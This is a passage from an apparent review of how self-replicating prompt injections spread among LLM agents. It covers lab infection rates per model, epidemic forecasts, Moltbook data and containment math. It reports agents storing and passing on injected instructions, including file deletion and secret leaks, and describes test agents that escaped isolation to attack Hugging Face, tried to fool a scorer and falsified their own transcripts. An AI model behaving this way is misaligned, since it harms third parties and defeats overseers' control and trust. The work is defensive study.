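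The rule counts meetings with different clean agents, so ten meetings with the same partner count as one. The number of contacts can vary widely even within one kind of system. In the simulated homes and workplaces of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an assistant received an average of 1.2 documents from other assistants at the lightest workload and 4.6 at the heaviest. Each of these documents was sent by another assistant, so assistants also had, on average, that many chances to infect someone. If every document went to a different clean assistant, an infection would need a *p* above 83% to grow at the lightest workload, but only above 22% at the heaviest.

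This calculation can use a single *p* only if later agents transmit as well as earlier ones. They did for the four actions, where infection rates fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed about the same, largely because agents usually copied the text word for word.

### Drift

Ideas that agents restated in their own words were less stable. When Papadopoulos and colleagues ran them through up to ten hops, some kept most of their meaning, while others gradually lost it. Two ideas were still spreading even though their meaning had changed. One about the rights of AI systems had become a custom of treating other agents as real, with no mention of rights, and one about American dominance had become an idea about depending on a particular kind of computer system.

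Part of the change came from the agents' default configuration file, which told them to be helpful and direct. Many agents combined the idea with these instructions instead of replacing them. Each agent also summarised what it had heard, often in a form the next agent would be more likely to accept. This may be why infection rates didn't fall as the original meaning faded. In Wu and colleagues' model, retelling makes an instruction less likely to spread, but here the surviving version could be milder and just as contagious.

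An operator may therefore need two reproduction numbers, one for the infection in any form and one for the original idea. Suppose an infected agent meets two others and infects each with probability 0.55, but only 80% of the new infections preserve the original idea. The infection as a whole has a reproduction number of 2 × 0.55 = 1.10 and grows. The original idea has a reproduction number of 1.10 × 0.8 = 0.88 and dies out. Measuring only the first number would exaggerate the danger if the changed versions are harmless, but testing only for the original idea would miss a changed version that is still spreading.

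Ideas also spread differently in the two experiments. When the researchers put ideas from the coding team into the chain, two failed to infect the first partner, one lasted only a few hops, and three got through all ten. Agents showed only weak signs of those three ideas, and the signs faded along the chain. An infection rate measured in a team that talks continuously may therefore be a poor guide to how ideas spread in a network whose agents forget between meetings.

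In longer runs of the four actions, Papadopoulos and colleagues found some evidence that copying errors had produced versions of the prompts that were better adapted to spreading. If this also happens in larger networks, an infection rate measured at the start of an outbreak could underestimate how fast the prompts spread later.

### Which agents are susceptible

Idle agents were easier to infect than busy ones, especially if their configuration file gave them no identity or goals. Giving agents coding tasks lowered the infection rate, mainly because infected agents focused on the work and failed to pass the text on. The tasks did not necessarily make agents harder to infect, and a busy agent could still keep the text in its files and spread it in a later session. Giving an agent a distinct personality did not protect it from the four actions. Agents were more cautious when told they were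 meeting through a social network, and a short warning in the configuration file stopped the actions from spreading.

Resistance also varied greatly between models. The table compares results for the idea of AI dominance in the coding team with results for the four actions in the chain.

| Model | AI dominance, coding team | Actions, chain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | immune | immune |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not reported | very resistant |
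| GPT-5.4 | immune | about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | immune | susceptible |
| Gemini 3 Flash | susceptible | susceptible |

Sonnet 4.6 stopped the infection before it could spread. Even when the text was in its own configuration file, the model removed it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a little easier to infect when its configuration file was empty. Both models treated self-replication itself as a sign of danger, so they resisted even fairly harmless content.

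GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5 seem to have judged prompts more by their content than by whether they were self-replicating. Neither model adopted the idea of AI dominance in the coding team, but both passed on actions in the chain. Haiku 4.5 passed on all four, including the one that deleted files. An action that would have leaked secrets never spread among Haiku agents, though it spread to some extent among Gemini 3 Flash agents. Harmful content generally spread less well, but a model that refused an openly harmful ideology did not always refuse a harmful action.

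The comparison may understate how susceptible some models are, because the researchers tuned their material on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. An attacker who targeted GPT-5.4 might have infected it more often. This is less of a concern for Sonnet 4.6, since attempts to adapt the material to that model also failed.

A model can also seem immune because it lacks the ability to carry an infection. DeepSeek V3.2 showed no infection with the AI welfare idea in the coding team, apparently because it failed to write anything in its memory file. Similarly, Lee and Tiwari's 2024 attacks succeeded less often against GPT-3.5 Turbo than against the stronger GPT-4o. When the attacks failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored the malicious instruction, while GPT-3.5 Turbo more often garbled it or did nothing. Morris II likewise almost always survived 20 hops through Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but survived 20 hops through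 Gemini 1.5 Pro only 64% of the time. An upgrade that makes a model more accurate could therefore make it a better carrier unless the upgrade also improves its judgment.

Newer models can still spread infections under some conditions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a later model than GPT-5.4. It reports that in the larger simulations with this model, an infection that travelled only in shared documents reached 60–80% of the agents, through chains of up to eight hops.

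In the main experiments, however, help from outside the network kept the text intact. When agents had to reproduce it from memory alone, the copies got worse at each hop. The 60–80% figure therefore can't be compared directly with the infection rates in the chain of forgetful agents. It shows that a recent model can keep an infection going if something repairs the copies, but not how far the infection would spread without those repairs.

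### One source or several

In the chain, every clean agent met exactly one infected agent, and more than half of the meetings with agents that carried the text in their configuration file led to infection, so a single source was enough. If each meeting counts as one dose, this infection belongs to Dodds and Watts's epidemic type, because the chance of infection after one dose, *P*₁, is more than half the chance after two doses, *P*₂. *P*₁ is 0.55, and half of *P*₂ can't exceed 0.5, however strongly a second source reinforces the first.

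The answer is less certain for agents that carried the text in other files, because it depends on *P*₂, which the experiment didn't measure. With a *P*₁ of 0.17, the infection would still behave like an epidemic if *P*₂ were at most 0.34. If *P*₂ were higher, a large outbreak could keep growing under conditions in which a small one would die out.

The number of messages cannot replace this measurement. Agents in the chain often exchanged four or more messages in one meeting, and the later ones may have won over partners who hesitated at first, but they all came from the same agent. In complex contagion, a second source must add something that repeated messages from the first do not, such as the impression that others have already accepted the idea. The image in *Agent Smith* and the instruction in Lee and Tiwari's town also spread through meetings between two agents, so the growth curves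 are consistent with simple contagion, but the experiments did not test for reinforcement.

The coding team offered more opportunity for reinforcement. Agents that had started uninfected began to promote the ideas to each other, and when the ideas were harmful, they often discussed converting or excluding teammates who had not joined. A holdout might hear the same idea from four or five others. The reported infection rates do not distinguish between agents that heard from one infected teammate and those that heard from several, so we can't tell from them whether the extra sources made infection more likely.

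To distinguish the effect of more sources from that of more attempts, a test could have some clean agents meet the same infected agent twice and others meet two different infected agents once each. If each meeting had an independent 55% chance of infection, about 80% of each group would be infected (1 − 0.45² ≈ 0.80), so a higher rate in the second group would be evidence that the number of sources matters.

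## Forecasting an outbreak from a measured infection rate

Laboratory tests measure how often one agent infects another, but an operator also needs to know how many agents an outbreak would reach. One way to estimate this is to put the measured rate into an epidemic equation. In *ClawWorm* (2026), later revised and renamed *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues did this for a population of 40,000 agents. They projected that the infection would persist in more than a third of the agents even if owners cleaned up half of all infections each cycle.

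### Infection, persistence and hops

A trial counted as a success only if the agent stored the attack's text in its core configuration file, carried out the attacker's extra task (the payload) after a restart, and passed the text on to a new agent.

In the revised version, Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on the OpenClaw framework with five models, three delivery routes and three payloads. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, and in 40% to 84% depending on the model. In four of the models, it succeeded 81% of the time through add-on packages, 59% when the infected agent wrote out the text itself, and 54% through web pages.

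These rates depend on what the researchers tested. The first version of the paper used only one model, Minimax M2.5, and reported a success rate of 85%. With that model and add-on packages, an adapted attack succeeded in 57% of trials on another framework, Hermes Agent, compared with 91% on OpenClaw. Hermes scans packages when an agent installs them and loads their full contents only when the agent needs them.

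Once the text was in the configuration file, it survived five restarts in all 90 persistence trials, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment.

Zhang and colleagues also followed the infection along chains of up to five hops. The mean length ranged from 3.0 to 4.8 hops and was shortest when a model had to rewrite the text at each hop. A model may summarise the text or leave out the instruction to store it, whereas web pages and packages preserve it. In the first version's tests of the rewritten text, all ten transfers in the first two hops succeeded, as did ten of the 12 later ones. This is only weak evidence of a gradual loss of meaning, because with a constant success rate of 91% per hop, the first ten transfers would all succeed about 39% of the time.

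The mean lengths also understate how far the infection could travel, because the tests stopped at five hops. Three of the five chains in the first version were still intact at that point. If 91% of transfers kept succeeding, a chain would average ten hops before it broke.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* corrects for this problem by separating chains that failed from chains that might have continued in a longer run. Of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 65 ended with the chain possibly still growing. After the correction, the estimated chance that a chain would continue another hop was 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 71% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

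### From one meeting to 40,000 agents

The projection uses the SIS equation, in which agents can catch the infection again after a clean-up. Suppose each infected agent contacts *k* others per cycle and infects each susceptible one with probability ASR, the attack success rate. At the start of an outbreak, one infection becomes 1 + *k*·ASR infections by the end of the cycle. If owners clear a share γ of infections per cycle, a fraction 1 − γ remains. Zhang and colleagues' results follow from converting these two multipliers into continuous rates of infection and recovery:

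β = ln(1 + *k*·ASR)

μ = −ln(1 − γ)

The infected share then settles at

I* = 1 − μ/β

or at zero if μ is larger than β. For the most resistant model, ASR is 0.40. With five contacts per cycle, β is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If owners clear half of the infections per cycle, μ is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the infected share is 1 − 0.69/1.10 = 37%. The table gives the results for other success and clearance rates.

| Model | Success rate | Infected if 5% cleared per cycle | Infected if 50% cleared per cycle | Clearance that stops the spread |
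|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most resistant | 40% | 95% | 37% | 67% |
| Average | 63% | 96% | 51% | 76% |
| Most susceptible | 84% | 97% | 58% | 81% |

The last column comes from the two multipliers. The infection shrinks if (1 − γ)(1 + *k*·ASR) is below one, which means that γ must be above

*k*·ASR / (1 + *k*·ASR).

At the average success rate, owners would have to find and clean up 3.15/4.15, or about 76%, of infected agents in every cycle. In the SIS model, the same clearance rate prevents an outbreak and ends one already under way, because the model has no hysteresis.

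The infection would also spread fast. At the average success rate and 5% clearance, the number of infected agents would almost quadruple each cycle at first. An outbreak starting from a single agent would reach half the population after about eight cycles. How long that takes in hours or days depends on how quickly agents make five contacts.

An outbreak that starts with one agent can still die out early by chance, with probability μ/β. At the average success rate and 50% clearance, this probability is 49%, even though the equation predicts that half of the agents will be infected.

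### Contacts and clearance

The experiment measured the success rate, but not the number of contacts or the clearance rate, which are assumed. With 5% clearance, an infection lasts about 20 cycles on average, so an infected agent makes about 100 contacts before its owner cleans it up. With that many contacts, almost any attack spreads widely, and even one that succeeded only 5% of the time would level off with 77% of agents infected. This is why the projections for the five models differ by only two percentage points, although their success rates differ by a factor of two. The projected 95–97% therefore depends more on the assumed contacts and clearance than on the models.

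The persistence trials support neither clearance rate. The agents never removed the text themselves, so in practice clearance would depend on owners and security tools. How quickly they would detect an infection is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of contacts, which makes a large difference when clearance is high. The table uses their average success rate.

| Contacts per cycle | Infected if 5% cleared | Infected if 50% cleared | Clearance that stops the spread |
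|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 39% |
| 2 | 94% | 15% | 56% |
| 5 | 96% | 51% | 76% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 86% |

Five contacts per cycle may be far too many for a private assistant but far too few for an agent that posts publicly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that on a forum that every agent reads, one post can reach all of them except its author. With 39,999 contacts per cycle, owners would have to clear more than 99.99% of infections per cycle. Few agents read every post, but the forecast still depends heavily on the kind of channel.

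In the projection, any of the 40,000 agents can also meet any other, but OpenClaw agents often meet in group chats. Suppose the population is split into separate groups of six, and each agent contacts the other five members in every cycle. The number of contacts and the success rate are the same as in the projection, but an outbreak from one seed can't infect more than six agents. A few agents that belong to several groups could spread it to other groups, so an operator would need to know how the groups overlap.

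Not every contact exposes an agent to the infection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* measured exposure and adoption separately. Clean assistants that read an infected document adopted the attacker's goal in 69–100% of cases, depending on the model, but only 18–55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. At the low end of both ranges, an agent would have about a 12% chance of infection per document it reads (0.69 × 0.18).

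In its simulations of 30 agents, infections grew roughly linearly, by one every two time steps, rather than exponentially as in the SIS projection. Agents infected in the first 15 steps infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. The reproduction number β/μ in Zhang and colleagues' projection is about 28 at the average success rate with 5% clearance, and about 2 with 50%. These figures are only roughly comparable, because a population of 30 soon runs out of susceptible agents and the researchers designed the simulations' sharing schedule so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach everyone.

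Success rates would probably be lower outside the laboratory as well. Zhang and colleagues tested agents in quiet channels, where little competed with the attacker's message. They note that real channels carry messages from people and other agents, and that someone might see the request and intervene. Some owners also change the default settings, although the strongest protection was rare in a survey of public configuration files. Zhang and colleagues expect real outbreaks to spread more slowly than their tests suggest.

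### Carriers that show no symptoms

The forecast is too optimistic because the success rate includes only agents that complete all three stages, and an agent can spread the infection without running its payload. In the four models for which Zhang and colleagues report separate stages, agents passed the text on in 76% of trials but completed all three stages in only 65%. In about 11% of trials, the agent was contagious but the trial counted as a failure.

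The attack with the lowest success rate can be the one that spreads most. In the first version of the experiment, one of the three payloads had an overall success rate of 75%, compared with 88% and 92% for the others. But agents stored and passed on the text containing this payload in 97% of trials, more often than with either of the others, even though the payload often failed to run.

Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers. They are most common when owners block the commands that the payload needs. In a test of this defence, the attack's overall success rate fell to zero, but agents still passed the text on in 70% of trials.

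In this case, the forecast depends on which rate is used. With the overall success rate of zero, the SIS equation predicts no spread. With the 70% transmission rate and five contacts per cycle, it predicts that 97% of agents will carry the infection at 5% clearance, and 54% will at 50% clearance. The infected agents would not run the payload, but all of them could start to if their owners relaxed the restriction. A forecast therefore needs one rate for transmission and another for harm. Clearance might also be slower than usual, because owners who look for harmful commands would find none.

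### What repeated attempts show

The projection gives every contact the same chance of success, whether or not the agent has already resisted. Zhang and colleagues' retries partly test this assumption. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the attack succeeded 54% of the time on the first attempt and 78% of the time within three attempts. If each attempt had an independent 54% chance, at least one of three would succeed 1 − 0.46³ = 90% of the time.

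The trials combined three routes with three payloads, and some combinations were probably much easier to resist than others, which could explain the shortfall. For example, the attack might succeed 84% of the time in half of the trials and 24% in the other half.

| | Easier half | Harder half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 84% | 24% | 54% |
| Up to three attempts | 99.6% | 56% | 78% |

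The averages match the observed results even though every attempt within each half is independent. The first attempt succeeds in most of the easy cases, so most retries are on the hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect when language models repeatedly attempt a set of problems. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially on each problem, but the average over all problems falls more slowly because the hardest ones remain.

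Another, simpler explanation is that the retries repeated only the first stage, in which the agent stores the text, so they could not help when the payload failed at a later stage. Across the four models with separate results, about 82% of agents that stored the text went on to complete the other stages. If that figure holds for DeepSeek-V3.2, the text was stored in about 66% of first attempts (0.54/0.82). With three independent attempts, the text would be stored in 96% of trials and the payload would succeed in 0.96 × 0.82 = 79%, almost exactly the observed rate. The 90% benchmark is therefore too high, and this model's results are little evidence against independence between attempts. GLM-5 and Nemotron departed further from independence.

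An outbreak stays smaller when resistance is fixed in certain agents than when it varies by chance. Suppose 63% of agents always accept the infection and the other 37% never do. The average success rate is still 63%, so an outbreak starts just as easily and the clearance needed to stop it is still 76%. But the infection can never spread to the resistant agents, so with five contacts per cycle and 5% clearance, it would settle at about 61% of the population instead of 96%.

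Because of the retries, the infection rate also depends on what counts as a contact. Counting each message as a contact gives DeepSeek-V3.2 a rate of 54%, and owners would have to clear 73% of infections per cycle to stop the spread. Counting a whole conversation, in which the infected agent can try three times, raises the rate to 78% and the required clearance to 80%.

### What a better forecast would need

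Wu and colleagues recommend separately measuring how often a first infection arises, which paths connect agents, and how often agents adopt a harmful course of action after exposure. They tested the last two in separate experiments, which they say do not demonstrate an outbreak. Forecasting an outbreak also requires knowing how often infected agents pass the infection on and how long they remain infected.

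Operators could get much of this from logs. A record of which agents read what, and when, would replace the guess of five contacts with counts of the different agents reached. Tracing each infection to its source would give a direct estimate of the reproduction number, although a small sample can mislead. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the highest early estimate was 2.1 for Kimi-K2.6, based on 25 infected agents. One of them infected 19 others, and without that agent the average would have been about 1.4.

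An infection can also grow within one group of agents even when the average rate predicts that it will die out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* proposes a matrix of reproduction numbers, with separate entries for transmission between classes of agent. Suppose half of the agents accept an infection 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and an infected agent makes 1.5 contacts before its owner cleans it up. If the two classes mix evenly, each infected agent causes 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 new infections and the outbreak dies out. If the more susceptible agents mostly meet each other, each causes up to 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, and the outbreak can grow. Agents that share a model or a framework might well form such a group.

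The forecast would also have to include infected files, because they remain after an owner has cleaned up the agent that wrote them. In one run in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, infections traced to one seed document stopped for 23 time steps and then spread to five more agents. A model that tracks only agents would have shown that branch as over. Cleaned agents could also be reinfected by documents they had already shared if those files aren't removed.

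Even with better inputs, a forecast should give a range of outcomes. In the smaller simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, runs with the same model and a similar workload ended with anywhere from none to all of the agents infected. When results from the four models were pooled, measures such as group size, average number of contacts and clustering had almost no correlation with the final proportion infected. The particular documents the first infected agent happened to share seemed to matter more.

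The most convincing test would be to predict an outbreak before observing it. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their projection with an outbreak in a large population, and there is little field evidence to compare it with. Papadopoulos and colleagues found almost no agent-to-agent spread in archived Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026.

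## What has been observed on deployed agent networks

Outside the laboratory, planted instructions have so far spread much less than forecasts suggest they could. By early December 2026, no public report had confirmed that a self-replicating prompt had passed through several generations of deployed agents. The most detailed records come from the social network Moltbook and an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 test agents found a way to communicate.

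### Moltbook's network

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It is a discussion site like Reddit, but agents post, comment and vote while humans watch. Within days, Fortune (2026) warned that malicious instructions could spread there on a mass scale.

Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, but far fewer accounts were active. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found 15,083 accounts that posted or commented in the first 12 days. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues counted 27,269 agents over nine days. According to *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat*, about 17,000 human accounts controlled 770,000 registered agents, an average of 45 each. Price and colleagues add that the platform did little or nothing to check whether an agent or a human was operating an account.

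Attention was extremely unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all accounts have equal shares and 1 when one account has everything, was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. Li, Ma and colleagues found a sparse network with prominent hubs and clustered neighbourhoods (*The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, 2026). The median post received two comments, while one post received 20,209.

Few agents answered each other. When Price and colleagues linked each commenter to the author of the post, only about 1% of links ran in both directions. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports a higher reciprocity, about 20%, but also found that 93.5% of comments received no reply. The reciprocity figures may differ because Price and colleagues could not see replies to comments, where an author is most likely to answer.

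Hubs lower the epidemic threshold most when they read as many agents as read them. On Moltbook, the accounts that received the most comments were mostly not the ones that commented most widely. In the earlier example of 100 agents with ten hubs, the threshold for β/μ was 0.08. If the hubs still had 22 readers each but read only four agents, like everyone else, the threshold would rise to 0.25, the same as in the network without hubs. However, comments are an imperfect measure of reading, because a popular agent might read hundreds of posts without commenting on any.

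### Attempts to spread instructions

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched an archive of 1.4 million Moltbook posts for self-propagating ideas. They first removed posts that mentioned a heavily advertised crypto token, which left 0.7 million. A keyword search reduced these to about 35,000, and a language model classified about 2,000 of those, written by only about 400 authors, as attempts to propagate something.

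The researchers then looked for copies by searching for posts that shared links, unusual names or phrases, or had similar meanings. In almost every group of related posts, one or a few accounts had written most of them. In the clearest example, posts asked agents to post in a particular community and pass the request on. Seven accounts, probably controlled by one person, posted this request at the same regular rate. A few other agents complied, but their posts stopped soon after the seven accounts did. The researchers found no sign that the request had spread from those few agents to any others.

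An infection with a reproduction number well below one would show this pattern. If each post led to 0.2 further posts on average, every planted post would eventually produce 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 0.25 others, so the original accounts would write four fifths of all the posts. The idea would seem active while those accounts kept posting and disappear soon after they stopped.

Crustafarianism, a mock religion for agents, was a partial exception. One agent wrote most of the posts about it, but others kept posting for a while after that agent slowed down. Some of this activity may have come through people, because the religion was also popular on the human internet. Other agents wrote fewer than ten posts that passed on its installation instructions.

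The search could have missed some kinds of spread. It looked for explicit requests in public posts, so it would not have found an agent that stored an instruction and passed it on privately. It also excluded the token campaign, which accounted for about half of the archive. Agents may have picked up that campaign from each other, or their owners may have set them all to post about it.

Other researchers counted different things and found many more suspicious posts. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, identified 506 prompt injections in a sample of 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the platform's first days. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* classed about one in ten of 137,014 items as injection attempts. Li and colleagues cite a study that found action-inducing language, which could include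 ordinary advice, in 18.4% of posts.

| What the researchers counted | Share of content |
|---|---|
| Attempts at self-propagation (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | 0.3% |
| Prompt injections (Simula) | 2.6% |
| Prompt injections (*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*) | 10% |
| Action-inducing language (study cited by Li and colleagues) | 18.4% |

These figures count attempted exposures and don't measure how many agents obeyed. The attempts may also have come from only a few sources. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, one of the researchers says the most prolific manipulators had been instructed to behave that way.

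Agents did act on what they read. Researchers at the security group Zenity Labs published posts with links to a site they controlled, and The Decoder reports that more than 1,000 agent endpoints visited it within a week. The posts did not ask agents to recruit others, so the test shows that many agents responded directly, but not whether they would pass an instruction on. Together with the archive, it suggests that getting agents to pass an instruction on was harder than getting them to read and follow it.

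### A simulated platform

Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook to test propagation safely. Six agents running Claude and Gemini models first filled it with posts and comments. A clean agent then browsed the site, where the newest post contained the self-propagating text. If the agent saved the text in its files, the researchers wiped its context, advanced the site by two hours and let the agent post again. Its new post became the source for the next agent.

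Some posts infected a first agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, but no repost infected a second agent, even when the content was harmless and the agents' configuration files contained no identity or goals. Similar prompts had passed through many hops in direct messages.

The failure seems to have occurred because agents were more suspicious of social media posts than of direct messages, and because other posts distracted them. The competing posts also affected what infected agents wrote. One agent, for example, turned a simple request into a long philosophical reflection that no longer worked as a request. In terms of Wu and colleagues' model, the agent's version kept too little of the original text.

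The researchers had some success when conventional software did the copying instead of the agent. This version passed one hop about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 5% with GPT-5.4, but failed with Haiku 4.5. The researchers did not test it over several hops.

The simulation was easier for the attacker than Moltbook in one way, because the planted post was always the newest when the clean agent arrived. It may have been harder in other ways, because agents that returned to the site often recognised the same few names, which might have made another post seem pointless.

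A test with one reader at a time also can't rule out an outbreak on a platform where each post has many readers. If the second hop failed in all of 100 trials, for instance, the true success rate could still be almost 3%. At that rate, a post with 50 readers would infect about 1.5 agents on average, enough for the outbreak to grow. The archive is stronger evidence on this point because its posts had a large potential audience and still produced no visible chain.

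### Near cases

Two other events in 2026 came close to an agent outbreak. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) describes how an attacker altered Cline, a software package, so that it installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 machines. But all the copies came from that one package and the new agents did not infect others, so the spread formed a star network with the compromised package at its centre.

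In September, OpenAI disclosed that its internal testing system had found self-replicating prompt injections in simulated environments. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that agents copied the injected text into their own emails and files, but OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulated tools. The finding adds to the laboratory evidence that self-replicating injections can work.

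### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The clearest case of a course of action spreading among agents involved no self-replicating prompt. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. It meant to isolate them, but some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

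METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

One agent started the board on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 had joined within a few hours. Many more arrived on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched new batches. Participation therefore grew partly because new agents kept entering the system, so a simple epidemic model with a fixed population would overestimate the speed of transmission.

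Early on 11 July, one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. After a second agent reproduced the result and posted it, hundreds dropped other projects to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Agents that arrived during the attack also joined very quickly.

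These agents had much in common before they made contact. About 95% were instances of one research model. Many had a task that was impossible to complete as intended, so they were already looking for a way to fool the scoring system. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their peers.

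The 90% figure therefore covers only agents that had already found the board and stayed on it, a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. An agent with a solvable task and no tendency to cheat might have responded quite differently to the same messages.

A few coordinators had a large influence on the board. One sent roughly 10% of all work assignments during its active periods, and the agents that received them often delegated further. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Its position resembled that of a hub, but unlike the hubs in contagion models, it also gave orders.

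Another practice, falsifying parts of one's own transcript, spread much less on the same board, so the network alone doesn't determine how far something spreads. About 7% of the agents in METR's dataset used a technique for this, though METR thinks the true share is somewhat higher. The technique may have been harder to use or less relevant to most agents.

Activity fell sharply on 12 July, after a large share of the runs ended at the same time, including those of all the attack's central coordinators. The attack had also produced little that helped the agents fool the scorer. The decline is therefore not evidence that the remaining agents had become resistant.

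### Why observation rarely reveals the type of contagion

To distinguish simple from complex contagion, researchers need to know how many different sources each agent had seen when it decided whether to repeat a claim, including the agents that did not repeat it. Moltbook's public data show who commented on a post but not who read it. They include vote totals but not voters' names, and Price and colleagues could retrieve at most 100 comments per post. If ten agents repeat a claim after reading it, the public record looks the same whether 20 agents read it (a 50% infection rate) or 1,000 did (a 1% rate).

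Agents may also behave alike for reasons other than contact. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* found that more than a third of messages were exact copies of widely used templates. Agents could have copied these from each other, but owners could also have given many agents the same instructions. Agents with different owners may still run on the same model, which can produce the same response to the same event. Because agents wake at different times, their posts would appear one after another and look like a cascade.

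Agents may also seek out others that already resemble them. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) attributes the distinctive language of agent communities to this attraction rather than to agents adapting to one another. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents on Moltbook, found that hostile early posts in a conversation were followed by more conflict in later replies. It describes the emotion as contagious, but a divisive topic might contribute to both the early hostility and the later conflict.

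Even when contact clearly matters, different mechanisms can produce cascades of the same size. Suppose about 90 of 100 agents on a message board join a project. Three explanations could fit:

- Under simple contagion, each report from another agent has an independent 30% chance of persuading a reader. After six or seven reports, about 90% have joined.
- Under complex contagion, 90 agents each need to see three participants. They all join soon after the third report.
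- Without any social influence, 90 agents join because the first report tells them about an opportunity that they would have taken anyway. The number of participants makes no difference.

Small cascades are just as ambiguous, because an instruction that stops after one hop could be a simple contagion below its epidemic threshold or a complex contagion that never reached enough agents at once. On Moltbook, the seven synchronised accounts appeared to be separate sources making the same request, and it still failed to spread. This is some evidence that a few extra sources weren't enough, but nobody knows how many agents saw posts from more than one of the accounts, or whether they recognised that a single operator ran them.

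The transcripts from the OpenAI incident come closer to the data researchers need, because they record much of what each agent read and did. Researchers could count how many participants each agent had seen before it joined. METR did not estimate how an agent's likelihood of joining changed with that number. Such an estimate would be difficult to interpret, because the number of participants visible on a shared board rises as the attack progresses, and agents might respond to either. METR also had to reconstruct when individual actions happened, and it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that sometimes made errors.

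Hundreds of agents switched after the second report. This may have been complex contagion, with the second agent's success making the first agent's claim credible. Alternatively, the second report may have reached more readers or explained the opportunity better. Comparing agents that had read only one report with agents that had read both would help separate these explanations.

### The record and the 95% forecast

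Zhang, Wei and colleagues forecast that an infection would persist in about 95% of agents, but that figure depends heavily on how many contacts an infected agent makes before its owner cleans it up. The absence of a confirmed outbreak therefore doesn't necessarily contradict their forecast.

With five contacts and 5% clearance, the infection dies out only if fewer than about 1% of contacts succeed. However, many Moltbook accounts were active far too briefly to fit these assumptions. Price and colleagues found a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last visible actions. If an infected agent made five contacts in one visit and never came back, the infection would die out at any success rate below 20%. Competing posts and lower trust would make a low success rate more likely.

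The forecast and the archive also cover different things. The forecast counts agents with infected configuration files, including any that never post in public, while the archive contains only posts and ends on 18 March 2026. There is also no public evidence that anyone released the laboratory attack on Moltbook. The archive therefore shows that the attempts people made there did not spread widely. It does not show what a better-designed attack would do among agents that exchange packages or private messages.

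The OpenAI incident doesn't confirm the forecast either, because the agents had their own reasons to join the attack. An operator who checked only for injected instructions would have found none.

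## Trials of immunization and containment

Immunization is any measure that makes an agent less likely to adopt a false claim or injected instruction or to pass it on, such as a warning, a filter or a locked configuration file. Epidemic theory predicts how many agents must be immunized to stop the spread. In trials with language models, protection has ranged from almost complete to almost none.

### How many agents to protect

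Suppose an infected agent would infect R others in an unprotected population. An operator immunizes a share *v* of the agents, and the measure blocks a fraction *e* of the infections that would otherwise have reached them. Each infection then fails with probability *ve*, so an infected agent causes R(1 − *ve*) new infections on average. The outbreak shrinks if this number is below one, which requires

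*v* > (1 − 1/R)/*e*.

| R | *e* = 100% | *e* = 80% | *e* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 63% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% | impossible |
| 5 | 80% | 100% | impossible |

In the cases marked impossible, the infection keeps growing even if every agent has the measure.

The formula assumes that infected agents are equally contagious whether or not they were protected. A measure that halves the chances of both catching an infection and passing it on therefore counts as *e* = 75%. Repeated attempts weaken partial protection. If a rule cuts the chance of infection per attempt from 60% to 30%, *e* is 50% for one attempt. Over three independent attempts, the chance of infection falls only from 94% to 66%, so *e* is 30%.

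### Which agents to protect

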